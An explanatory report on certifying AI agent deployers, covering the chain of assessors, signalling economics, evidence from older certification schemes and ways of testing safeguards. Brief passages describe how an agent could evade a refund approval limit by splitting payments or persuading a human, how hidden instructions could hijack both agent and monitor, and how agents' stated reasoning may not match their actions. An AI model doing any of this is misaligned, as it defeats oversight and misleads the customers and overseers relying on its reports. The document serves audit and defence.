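# Certifying that an AI deployer follows recognised safety practices: how adoption is proved to customers, and what the proof leaves out

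## What the customer cannot see, and who can vouch for it

To certify an AI deployer, an outside party examines how the company runs its AI systems and states in writing whether the company meets a named set of requirements. The methods come from older fields such as product safety, accounting and information security. They have a new use with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and take actions, such as sending messages or issuing payments, with little direct supervision.

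Suppose an energy retailer buys an AI agent that answers customers' billing questions, changes their addresses and pays refunds. The vendor tells the retailer that any refund above €200 needs a human's approval, that the system logs every action, and that a monitor flags odd behaviour. The software runs on the vendor's servers, so the retailer sees only the chat window and the refunds that reach its own ledger. It cannot see which permissions the vendor actually gave the agent, read the full logs, or tell whether anyone looks at the monitor's alerts.

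Something close to this went wrong in August 2025 with Drift, an AI sales chat agent from the software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their own systems through access tokens, which are digital keys that let one service into another without a password. Thieves used stolen tokens to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, a provider of customer databases. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. According to The Record, the intruder had been inside Salesloft's code account from March to June, months before customers heard anything. Salesloft's first notice, on 20 August, asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but gave no hint that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Eight days later, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025)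 advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Outsiders sometimes find such weaknesses without the vendor's help. *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) describes how the researcher Eaton Zveare found two basic security flaws in Credit Nirvana, an Indian debt-collection platform that uses AI. One flaw exposed 315,000 call recordings, and the other exposed 6.6 million accounts. The company fixed both on the day it learned of them, and there is no report that anyone else used them. But few buyers have Zveare's skills, and a buyer who tests a vendor's live system for flaws may be breaking the law.

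Public documents do not fill the gap. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) went through what developers had published about 30 prominent agents, looking for information on eight safety-related fields for each. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 fields. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 agents had no information on third-party testing. Products for businesses, the kind the retailer would buy, had the largest share of empty fields, at 69 of 104, and for many of them the researchers could not tell whether the vendor monitors individual runs. The researchers ran no tests of their own, so an empty field means only that they found no public information. The safeguard may still exist, and a vendor may show a paying customer more than it publishes.

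Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that vendors have reasons to keep quiet about their systems' weaknesses. A company that documents them gives useful information to competitors and to anyone who might sue, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids that risk. They compare the result to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Buyers who cannot tell careful firms from imitators discount everyone's claims, so care earns no premium. The logic is sound, but their evidence from AI markets is thin and comes largely from surveys of investors. In one survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% expected firms with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good.

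### Whose safeguards, and which ones

Several companies are usually involved in building and running one agent, so it helps to know whose conduct is in question. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, names three main parties. The model developer trains the AI model. The system deployer (here "the deployer") builds and runs the larger system on top of that model, which includes writing the standing instructions, connecting the model to tools and supplying the interface. The user starts an instance of the agent and sets its goals.

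One company can hold two of these roles or share a role with another company. In the white paper's example, a scheduling assistant runs on OpenAI's model and infrastructure, while a separate firm designs the app. OpenAI is the model developer, and both companies are deployers. The energy retailer could also become a deployer if its staff configure the agent and decide which refunds need approval. Staufer and colleagues found this arrangement typical of business platforms, where neither the platform nor its client fully sees what the other has contributed.

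The division matters because each party can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and ends up with a non-refundable plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have kept the credit card back. Their remedy is a baseline of practices that everyone expects of a prudent party, so that after an accident one can ask who fell short of it. They proposed seven:

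- Suitability testing: the deployer or user checks that the agent does the intended task reliably, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
- Limits on actions, and approval: the deployer blocks some actions outright and requires a human to authorise others, such as large irreversible payments.
- Default behaviour: without instructions to the contrary, the agent takes the least disruptive course, and it asks when the user's goal is unclear.
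- Legible activity: the user can read a record of what the agent did and, as far as possible, of its reasoning.
- Automatic monitoring: a second AI system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions and flags what looks wrong.
- Attributability: each running agent carries an identifier that leads back to an accountable person or company.
- Interruptibility: the user can shut the agent down at any time, along with any further agents it has started.

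The white paper offered these as "building blocks" for practices that the industry had yet to agree on. It ended its discussion of each one with a short list of open questions, including what would count as sufficient testing and how a deployer could know that its monitor catches mistakes. Because the paper sets no pass mark, a vendor that claims to follow the seven practices has not yet claimed anything definite, and an assessor could not certify anyone against the paper as it stands.

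Shavit and colleagues also called the seven practices "insufficient" on their own, even for the systems of 2023. They noted, for example, that none covers protection against attackers who hijack an agent. Salesloft could have adopted all seven and still lost its customers' tokens in the Drift theft, because none deals with how a deployer protects the keys it holds.

The white paper mentions certification only in a footnote, which suggests that an agent's identifier could list any certifications the agent has received, so that a third party could look them up before dealing with the agent.

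### A ladder of proof

The retailer can ask for several kinds of proof, which differ mainly in who carries out the assessment. The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that write most global technical standards. It distinguishes between assessments by the supplier, the customer and an independent body.

The deployer's own statement, which ISO/IEC calls a declaration, ranks lowest. It is still the deployer's own if an outside consultant did the checking under the deployer's control. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, write that buyers generally accept a declaration where a failure would do little harm, where false claims bring suitable penalties, or where someone can take bad products off the market. An agent with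 access to thousands of household accounts does not meet the low-harm condition, so a retailer that accepts a declaration is relying on the penalties for false claims.

A customer can get stronger assurance by auditing the deployer, with its own staff or a hired auditor. The auditor then works for the party at risk and can ask about the specific agent in use and its permissions. But such audits are expensive, and a vendor can't host one for every customer. Salesloft advertised more than 5,000 customers, and no vendor can open its systems to that many separate audit teams. A small customer has little leverage to insist on its own audit.

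An assessor who neither supplies the agent nor intends to use it can examine the deployer once and write an independent report for many customers, so that they don't each have to examine the deployer themselves. Test reports are one example. SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's own description of its controls, are another. The reader still has to decide whether the findings are good enough.

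With a certificate, the assessor makes that decision. It compares the evidence with the requirements of a named standard, concludes that the deployer or its product meets them, and states this formally. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, while AIUC-1 involves testing the agent itself. Many schemes also require repeat checks, called surveillance, to keep the certificate valid, and the assessor can suspend or withdraw it. A certificate is quicker to read than a report but gives less detail.

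The strongest assurance is an accredited certificate. An accreditation body has examined the assessor that issues it and confirmed that the assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in this kind of work. Unaccredited assessors can also issue certificates, but the customer then has only the assessor's word that it is competent.

The ladder ranks statements by how independent their makers are, not by how much those makers examined, so a customer does not always learn more from a statement on a higher rung. If the retailer's own auditor spends a week reading the agent's refund logs, the retailer will probably learn more about that agent than it would from an accredited certificate covering the vendor's policies.

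### The chain behind a certificate

An accredited certificate reaches the retailer through a chain of organisations:

standard-setter → accreditation body → assessor → deployer → relying party

The relying party is whoever acts on the certificate, usually a customer who did not commission or pay for the assessment. Each of the other parties promises something different.

| Link | In the retailer's case | What it promises |
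|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | ISO, for example | The requirements suit the purpose they name |
| Accreditation body | A national body such as ANAB in the United States | The assessor is competent, impartial and consistent |
| Assessor | A certification firm | On the evidence it examined, the deployer met the requirements, within the stated scope |
| Deployer | The agent's vendor | The evidence was true and complete, and the practices continue after the assessor leaves |
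| Relying party | The retailer | Nothing; it has to check that the scope covers the agent it is buying |

Scope is the list of what the assessor examined: which agent, model version, tools, data and period.

People often confuse these roles. ISO's name appears on many certificates, but ISO writes standards and does not certify anyone. A scheme owner may also set rules for how assessors work. The owner can be a separate organisation or, under the ISO/IEC definitions, the assessor that applies the scheme.

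A failure anywhere in the chain makes the result unreliable, even if everyone else did their work well. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If a standard meant to ensure electrical safety covers only the cord, a competent laboratory can honestly pass a pot with a hazardous heating element. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a vendor citing a data storage standard as proof that its agent will not pay refunds to fraudsters.

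Accreditation bodies check assessors, but no higher authority accredits the accreditation bodies. They declare their own compliance with a standard called ISO/IEC 17011, as Carnahan and Phelps note, and their peers from other countries then evaluate them against it. IAF (2025), the international forum that used to coordinate this work for certification, describes peer evaluation as the basis of confidence in the system. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has managed the agreements under which these bodies recognise one another's results, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. The customer's assurance therefore ultimately rests on a self-declaration checked by peers. This is much better than a self-declaration alone, but it depends on the peers being willing to fail one another.

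The promises in the table are not a warranty either. ISO/IEC state that the assurance in a statement of conformity does not by itself give a contractual or other legal guarantee. If the retailer wants compensation when a certified agent fails, it needs a contract or an insurance policy that provides for it.

### Adopted, effective, safe

Even a flawless chain supports only the claim that the assessor examined, and vendors tend to blur three different claims in their marketing. The €200 refund limit shows how they differ.

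The weakest claim is that the vendor has adopted the safeguard. An assessor can confirm this by reading the policy and checking the setting in the software on the day of the visit.

To support the stronger claim that the safeguard works, the assessor needs evidence covering a period of time, which auditors call evidence of operating effectiveness. The assessor would check whether every refund above €200 in the past six months had an approval on file, and whether the approver had enough time and information to refuse. Shavit and colleagues warn that someone who must approve many decisions quickly may approve them without proper review. They also describe how an agent could get round a hard limit by permitted means, for example by emailing a person and persuading them to take the forbidden action. Similarly, if an agent split a €600 refund into three of €200, none would need approval and the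 approval log would show no breach.

The claim that the agent is safe goes further still, because it covers everything the agent might do, not just one safeguard. Evidence about individual parts is not enough to establish it. Shavit and colleagues point out that rare errors compound over long sequences of actions. If each step goes right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 50-step task finishes without an error only about 60% of the time. And even if the refund limit worked perfectly, it would not stop the agent from telling one customer another customer's address.

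Papakonstantinou and colleagues similarly distinguish responsible AI, which they treat as a company's internal process, from trustworthy AI, which outsiders can verify from real-world outcomes. They want certificates to cover outcomes, including evidence of benefit, and found that none of the ten governance instruments they reviewed required such evidence. Most customers do not need evidence of benefit. The retailer would be content to know that the agent does not leak data or pay the wrong people.

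The customer often gets much less. Staufer and colleagues included HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, among their case studies. HubSpot lists compliance credentials for Breeze, including SOC 2, and names the firm that carried out a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. The researchers found no published account of the firm's methods or results. From that record, a customer can reasonably believe that HubSpot has adopted recognised data-security controls and that somebody has tried to break in. The customer would still have to ask whether the attempt succeeded and how an agent built on Breeze behaves once it is running without approvals.

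## Working out how much a certificate tells the customer

A certificate helps the energy retailer only if careless vendors find it harder to get than careful ones do. If any vendor can buy one, the retailer learns nothing by asking for it. Economists worked out the conditions in the 1970s, with used cars and college degrees as their examples. Researchers have since tested certificates in several fields, with mixed results.

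### When careful deployers can set themselves apart

Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'" showed that buyers' distrust can drive careful sellers out altogether. Suppose a year's use of a careful deployer's agent is worth $400,000 to the retailer, while a careless deployer's agent is worth only $100,000 because it pays out many bad refunds. The retailer can't tell the two apart. If 60% of deployers are careful, an agent picked at random is worth 0.6 × $400,000 + 0.4 × $100,000 = $280,000, and the retailer will pay no more than that. A careful deployer that spends $300,000 a year on its agent would lose money at this price, so it leaves the market or cuts its safeguards. The retailer then expects every agent to be careless and offers $100,000. Both sides are worse off, since the retailer would have paid $350,000 for an agent it knew to be careful.

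King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, apply this reasoning to certificates. They distinguish choosing a good supplier from checking, once the contract is signed, that the supplier keeps its promises. Ford had the second problem because it could not see whether its tyre supplier, Bridgestone-Firestone, was maintaining its process controls. When quality practices broke down during a strike at one plant, the faulty tyres seriously harmed both companies.

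For the choosing problem, King and colleagues draw on the economist Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that a diploma can identify productive workers even if college does nothing for their productivity. This works on two conditions. College must cost less productive people more, in effort and money, and the extra pay for graduates must cover the cost for productive people but not for the others. For deployers the conditions come to:

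cost to a careful deployer < benefit of the certificate < cost to a careless deployer

Suppose the certificate brings in $200,000 of extra profit. A careful deployer already keeps logs and approval records, so certifying costs it $80,000 in audit fees and staff time. Certifying would cost a careless deployer $300,000, because it would have to build the missing controls and run them for months before an assessor would pass it. The careful deployer gains $120,000 by certifying and the careless one would lose $100,000, so only careful deployers apply. The retailer can then rely on the certificate without knowing much about the audit.

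The gap between the two costs has to come from the examination, because both kinds of deployer pay the same fee. If a lenient assessor starts selling the same certificate for $10,000 and passes everyone, a careless deployer gains $190,000 by buying one, and a careful deployer saves $70,000 by switching. Once customers notice that every vendor is certified, they stop paying the extra $200,000, even to deployers that went through the strict audit. Customers can prevent this only if they can tell the assessors apart. The danger is greatest where companies pick and pay their own assessors, as factories did in the pollution audits that economists studied in Gujarat, India.

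Separation can fail even when every assessor is honest. If customers care so little that the certificate brings in only $50,000, careful deployers won't get it. If a large public buyer demands it for contracts worth $400,000 in profit, careless deployers will pay their $300,000 to get it too. That may be a good outcome, because a deployer that has built the missing controls is less careless than before, but customers can no longer use the certificate to find the companies that were careful all along.

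King and colleagues see a paradox in designing standards. The more a standard's practices help a weak company run better, the less its certificate signals superior performance. If the required controls would save the careless deployer $120,000 in fraudulent refunds, its net cost of certifying falls from $300,000 to $180,000, which is less than the $200,000 benefit, so it certifies too.

### From certificate to probability

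Some careful deployers never apply for a certificate, and some careless ones receive one. The retailer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to allow for both.

Take 100 deployers, 60 of them careful. If 70% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones hold a certificate, there are 42 careful and 4 careless certified deployers. A certified deployer is therefore careful with a probability of 42/46, or about 91%. Among the 54 without a certificate, 18 are careful, which is 33%. As a formula:

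P(careful | certified) = P(certified | careful) × P(careful) / P(certified) = 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.46 ≈ 0.91

If half of the careless deployers get certified instead, there are 20 of them alongside the 42 careful ones, and the probability falls to 68%. The retailer started at 60%, so it has learned very little from the certificate. The table gives other cases, all with 60% of deployers careful.

| Careful deployers with a certificate | Careless deployers with a certificate | Chance that a certified deployer is careful | Chance that an uncertified deployer is careful |
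|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 91% | 33% |
| 70% | 50% | 68% | 47% |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 90% | 54% | 82% |
| 1.4% | 0.2% | 91% | 60% |

When careless deployers are more likely than careful ones to get certified, as in the fourth row, the retailer should trust a certified vendor less than an uncertified one. The last row resembles a new scheme that hardly anyone has joined. A certificate there is as informative as in the first row, because careful deployers are still seven times as likely as careless ones to hold one. But the retailer learns almost nothing from a missing certificate, so rejecting every uncertified vendor would make no sense.

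The probability that a certified deployer is careful also depends on how many deployers are careful to begin with. If only 20% are, the scheme in the first row raises it to 64%.

The retailer doesn't know these rates. An assessor can count the certificates it has issued, but not how many went to careless clients, because it would not have certified a client it recognised as careless.

### Why a certifier may reveal only a pass

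A score would be more useful to the retailer than a bare pass, but a certifier may not want to provide one. In the class of markets studied in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999), a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose, for illustration, that agents' value to customers is spread evenly from minus $100,000, for one that loses more than it saves, to plus $300,000. The certifier passes every agent worth at least zero and publishes nothing else. Customers know that the agents that passed are worth $150,000 on average, so they pay that much for any of them and refuse the rest. A deployer that can pass will therefore pay the certifier almost $150,000, since it can't sell its agent otherwise. If the certifier published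 exact values, a deployer whose agent was worth $5,000 could charge only $5,000 and would never pay such a fee. When the certifier publishes only a pass, customers avoid harmful agents but pay the same for a barely acceptable agent as for an excellent one.

Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn about sellers, whereas in the example of the lenient assessor it made the certificate worthless. The results differ because Lizzeri's buyers know the rules each certifier has announced, and the certifiers keep to them. A certifier can therefore attract good sellers by offering a more precise verdict. A lenient assessor does well only while customers mistake its certificate for a strict assessor's.

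*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) gives another explanation for certificates that report only a pass. In its model, the seller chooses the test and decides whether to disclose the result, and simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. A deployer is in a similar position if it can choose among AI certificates and keep quiet about a failed attempt. The paper also finds that a planner acting for society could improve the outcome by raising the pass mark.

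### Website seals

To test the theory on a certificate, a researcher has to know which companies were really careful, and that is normally hidden. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found a way round this for the seals that many websites displayed as a sign of good privacy practice. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that ran automated tests on websites. Its systems gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. They also installed sites' programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman combined these results with the member lists of two certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, for about half a million popular sites.

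By SiteAdvisor's measure, 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of sites without one. Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal, so a visitor who saw it should have trusted the site slightly less. One certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software known to install itself without consent and to disguise itself as a printer driver when users tried to remove it.

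Popular or complicated sites might be more likely both to seek a seal and to fail an automated test. Edelman therefore controlled for traffic and type of site, and separately analysed sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The negative association between having TRUSTe's seal and passing the test remained statistically significant.

Edelman argues that worthless seals survive because some users are slow to learn that they are worthless, or never do, so the good reputation of a scheme's first members benefits worse sites that join later. Archived lists of TRUSTe's members fit this account. None of the 28 certified sites on the January 1998 list were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. But Edelman had only recent data on the sites' behaviour, so he had to assume that they had always behaved the same way.

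BBBOnLine did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287. It charged up to $7,000 a year, close to TRUSTe's maximum of $7,999, but it examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. This fits Spence's condition, since checks keep out careless applicants in a way that a fee does not, but three bad sites are too few to prove that the checks made the difference. The difference between BBBOnLine's members and other sites was not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads, members were estimated to be less trustworthy than non-members. Strict checks also limited the scheme's reach. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new ones.

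TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version appeared, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's numbers. A visitor needs to know how many careless sites were certified, which can't be worked out from the failure rate among all applicants. Edelman also judged TRUSTe's later enforcement weak, reporting that it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

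A better objection is that Edelman tested for things TRUSTe never certified. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid spyware. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied that users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. His study therefore doesn't establish whether the 50 sites broke TRUSTe's rules, but it does show that visitors were wrong to infer from the seal that a site was safe to use.

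### Environmental certificates and pollution

Much more research exists on ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems. To be certified, a company needs measures including environmental policies and targets, staff training and internal audits, but the standard doesn't limit how much the company pollutes. That makes it closely comparable to ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI. A customer might hope an ISO 14001 certificate means that the supplier is cleaner than its competitors, or that it is getting cleaner.

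King and colleagues studied 7,899 US manufacturing facilities from 1995 to 2001. They compared each plant's toxic waste, weighted by how poisonous it was, with the amount expected from a plant of that size and industry. Certified plants were more likely to have a working management system, so the certificates were accurate on that point. Plants with such a system also tended to improve the following year. Yet certified plants had worse waste records than their peers. A buyer who chose certified suppliers to get clean ones would, on average, have done worse than one who chose at random within the industry.

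King and colleagues argue that dirtier plants were more likely to certify because they gain more from a management system and have more need to show customers that they are making an effort. Plants were also more likely to certify if their potential buyers were far away or abroad, which suggests that certificates stand in for inspections that buyers cannot easily make. King and colleagues found no significant evidence that certification itself led to improvement, but most certified plants had not held their certificates for long.

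Other studies have found more improvement among certified facilities. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied over 3,000 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than the others did. The result held after they allowed for past emissions and for the chance that plants already improving were the ones that certified. King and colleagues consider the two studies consistent, because Potoski and Prakash did not separate the effect of having a management system from the effect of certifying it.

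*The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* (Zobel, 2016) followed 66 certified and 50 uncertified manufacturers in Sweden over 12 years. After allowing for improvements firms had made before adopting the standard, it found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in any of six environmental areas. With only 116 firms, it could easily have missed a small effect.

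*Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 earlier studies that used measured emissions or energy use instead of managers' opinions, with conflicting findings. Its own analysis covers up to 512 large multinationals from 2013 to 2022 and predicts each company's figures partly from its own past figures. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of certified facilities was associated with roughly 1.4% lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy in the same year. Simpler statistical models of the same data mostly showed no effect. The researchers argue that those models are biased because they ignore how slowly energy use changes, but still call their own result an association. Some unmeasured change in a company, such as new management, could have led both to more certificates and to lower emissions.

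A meta-analysis by Erauskin‐Tolosa, Zubeltzu‐Jaka and colleagues (2020) pooled 53 studies of 182,926 companies and found a positive link between environmental certification and performance. Pooling makes the average more precise, but it can't remove bias from self-selection that the original studies failed to handle. On balance, the evidence favours a modest improvement among certified companies, but it gives a customer much less reason to think that a certified supplier is cleaner today than an uncertified one.

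### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme launched in 2014, has the most impressive numbers of any certificate. It covers five basic technical controls against common internet attacks. For the standard certificate, a company assesses itself and a certification body verifies the answers. For the stricter Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. Companies with a turnover under £20 million can get £25,000 of free cyber insurance when they certify, so an insurer has a record of their losses.

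Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites 2022 insurance data showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. A few months later, Anne W wrote in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim. She credited the number to the provider of the free insurance and gave no sample size or method. The UK government's cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, presented the 92% figure in an October 2024 speech as proof that the scheme works.

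The figure can't prove that, because companies choose whether to certify. According to The Record, just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, out of more than 5 million that could have. A company that certifies when over 99% do not is probably unusual in other ways. Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never certified. The holders rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for those that had never certified. They also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway. Pye Tait notes that they may be overconfident about this, or "more predisposed to being cyber secure".

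This self-selection does no harm to a customer choosing a supplier. If careful companies are the ones that certify, the certificate identifies them, whether or not it made them safer. An insurer can set its prices on the same basis. But a minister who wants every company to certify needs to know what happens when a reluctant company goes through the process, and the 92% is no guide to that. A legal requirement would also weaken the signal, because customers could no longer tell which companies would have certified voluntarily.

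The controls themselves probably reduce risk to some extent. Pye Tait cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet. Evidence from customers is weaker. Clark said that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers experience fewer incidents through those suppliers. Pye Tait asked 315 certificate holders that used the scheme to manage supplier risk whether they had noticed a reduction in such incidents. Of these, 8% had, 35% had not, and 57% found it too hard to say.

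### The case for certifying AI

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of failures, losses or insurance claims between certified and uncertified deployers of AI agents. Such a comparison would need a measure of behaviour that neither the deployer nor the certifier controls, like the one Edelman got from SiteAdvisor. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures, whereas aviation has compulsory incident reports and regulators track the side effects of medicines on sale. The voluntary AI Incident Database lacks the authority and coverage to fill that gap. For now, the retailer has to use an audit's strictness to guess how many careless deployers pass it.

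Papakonstantinou and colleagues still argue for independent certification. A company's own safety staff are a fragile safeguard, they write, because management can cut them back with little outside visibility. Meta disbanded its responsible AI team, and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division. Laws have more force but arrive late, and certification can operate in the meantime. Connecticut has begun to combine law and certification. A law signed there in June 2026 creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify whether AI systems meet goals the state sets.

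One proposal is to issue certificates in tiers, with stronger evidence required at each level, as in LEED, a four-level rating system for green buildings. Tiers would give the retailer more information than a simple pass, but if Lizzeri is right, a dominant profit-seeking certifier may see no advantage in offering them. The proposal also calls for certifiers to be independent of the AI industry and under public-interest governance, which might help.

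One objection they consider is that many companies lack the measurements such a certificate would require. They answer that leading AI developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which an assessor would only have to standardise and verify. This is a fair answer for large developers, but the retailer is dealing with a small vendor that has built a billing agent on someone else's model, and a company like that may have few such records.

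Another objection, which they call perhaps the most practical, is that buyers may keep choosing by price, convenience, speed or brand. In the earlier example, the certificate would then bring in less than the $80,000 it costs the careful deployer, and nobody would certify. They reply that the certificate has to become part of procurement rules, investors' checks, insurance pricing and regulation, so that it counts even when individual buyers don't think about it. They cite SOC 2, which became close to compulsory for many software vendors because large customers began to ask for it.

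Evidence from other schemes suggests that buyers can create demand for certification. Ford, GM and Toyota said they preferred ISO 14001-certified facilities, and King and colleagues found that suppliers to carmakers were much more likely to get certified. In Pye Tait's survey, 69% of Cyber Essentials holders thought the certificate had made them at least slightly more competitive, although some interviewees said customers still sent them the same long questionnaires.

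A certificate can be in demand without being informative. Hundreds of websites renewed their TRUSTe seals every year, and Edelman cites research on price-comparison sites, which found that merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. If purchasing departments start to require AI certificates without asking who issued them and on what evidence, a careless deployer with a $10,000 certificate will win as much extra business as a careful one that paid $80,000.

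## Turning a safety practice into a claim that can be checked

Before an assessor can check a statement like "We keep a human in the loop", someone has to turn the practice into a requirement that states what must happen and when. The deployer then needs a control, the mechanism that makes it happen, and the control has to leave evidence the assessor can examine.

One of the seven practices that Shavit and colleagues proposed is requiring approval for risky actions. A deployer might turn this into a requirement that an employee approve any refund above $100 before the AI agent pays it. The control could be a payment service that rejects larger refunds unless they carry a valid approval. The evidence would include the service's settings, the result of an attempt to pay $101 without approval, and six months of refund and approval records.

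One practice can lead to several controls. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) maps human approval both to an approval gate for sensitive actions and to dual control for high-risk ones. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026) recommends that each control come with "evidence hooks", a list of the logs, settings and reports that would demonstrate it. A deployer that writes this list early finds out which records it isn't keeping and still has time to start keeping them.

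### Design and operation

*AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the regulator of US company auditors, sets out two stages for testing a financial control. Design effectiveness means that the control would prevent or detect the errors in question if competent people operated it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness means that it runs as designed and that the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so. A refund limit can fail at either stage. If the software checks each payment separately and never adds them up, the design is faulty. If the support team switches the check off during the Christmas rush, the control fails in operation, even if its design is sound.

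The standard ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never sufficient by itself. For the refund limit, the strongest test is for the assessor to submit a $101 refund and check whether the limit is enforced.

The most useful documents for an assessor to inspect are those that a control produces as it runs, such as approval records. A written policy is the weakest evidence a deployer can offer, because it reads the same whether or not anyone follows it and so amounts to management's own account of what happens. The assessor still needs the policy to know what to test. In a draft requirement on human intervention in AI systems, HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, assesses the written policy separately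 from whether the company measures how well the control works and deals with the problems it finds.

Under the PCAOB standard, testing a control over a longer period gives more evidence that it works, and auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them. Auditors traditionally check a sample. If 1 in 200 large refunds lacked approval, a random sample of 60 would miss the problem about 74% of the time. An AI agent's records are digital, so an assessor can often check all of them, and the main worry is then whether any are missing.

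### What an assessor can test

The seven practices differ in how far testing can go.

| Practice | What an assessor can inspect or test | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability testing | Results on realistic tasks, with some tests repeated | That the agent copes with requests nobody thought to test |
| Limits and approval | Attempts at forbidden actions; approvals matched to payments | That approvers understood what they approved |
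| Default behaviour | Responses to unclear instructions, over repeated runs | That the agent is as cautious in other situations |
| Legible activity | The action log, compared with records the agent doesn't write | That the agent's stated reasoning is what led to its actions |
| Automatic monitoring | Planted misbehaviour, and how quickly staff respond to the alert | That the monitor catches misbehaviour of other kinds |
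| Attributability | A sample of actions traced back to an accountable person | Who was really using a shared or stolen account |
| Interruptibility | Shutdown drills in the middle of a task | That someone will notice a problem in time to use the switch |

Tests of shutdown, limits and logging give the clearest results. To test shutdown, the assessor can start a task, have the agent launch a second agent, give the stop order and check that both stop. The assessor should also check what work they leave unfinished. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a scheduling agent is stopped after sending two of five meeting invitations. They suggest that agents prepare a fallback, such as a message telling the two invitees that the meeting may not happen. To test logging, the assessor can have the agent carry out 20 known actions, then check that the log contains all of them. *A Five-Plane Reference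 Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists what each entry should establish, including who acted, under whose authority, on what data, under which policy and with what outcome.

Monitoring is partly testable, but a monitor can fail together with the agent it watches. Instructions hidden in a customer's message might hijack the agent and then the monitor when it reads the same message. An assessor should therefore plant some attacks aimed at both the agent and the monitor.

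Suitability is harder to judge as a pass or fail. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested three agents for data leaks on 12 realistic tasks, in areas such as customer support, with no attacker involved. None of the agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. Requiring a perfect score would have failed all three, but any lower pass mark has to be justified, and so does the choice of tasks. One partial answer is to set "floors", conditions the agent must meet however good its average score, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes for agents in banks. A floor for the refund agent might be that it never tries to pay an account other than the customer's, but floors only cover dangers that someone has already thought of.

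An assessor can confirm that a deployer keeps an agent's reasoning traces, the step-by-step notes the agent produces as it works, and shows them to users. But Shavit and colleagues cite early research in which models sometimes did not rely on their written reasoning, and they warn that an agent asked to explain itself afterwards will probably make something up. The assessor can use traces to decide what to examine, but should base the verdict on what the agent did.

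### A refund agent with a $100 limit

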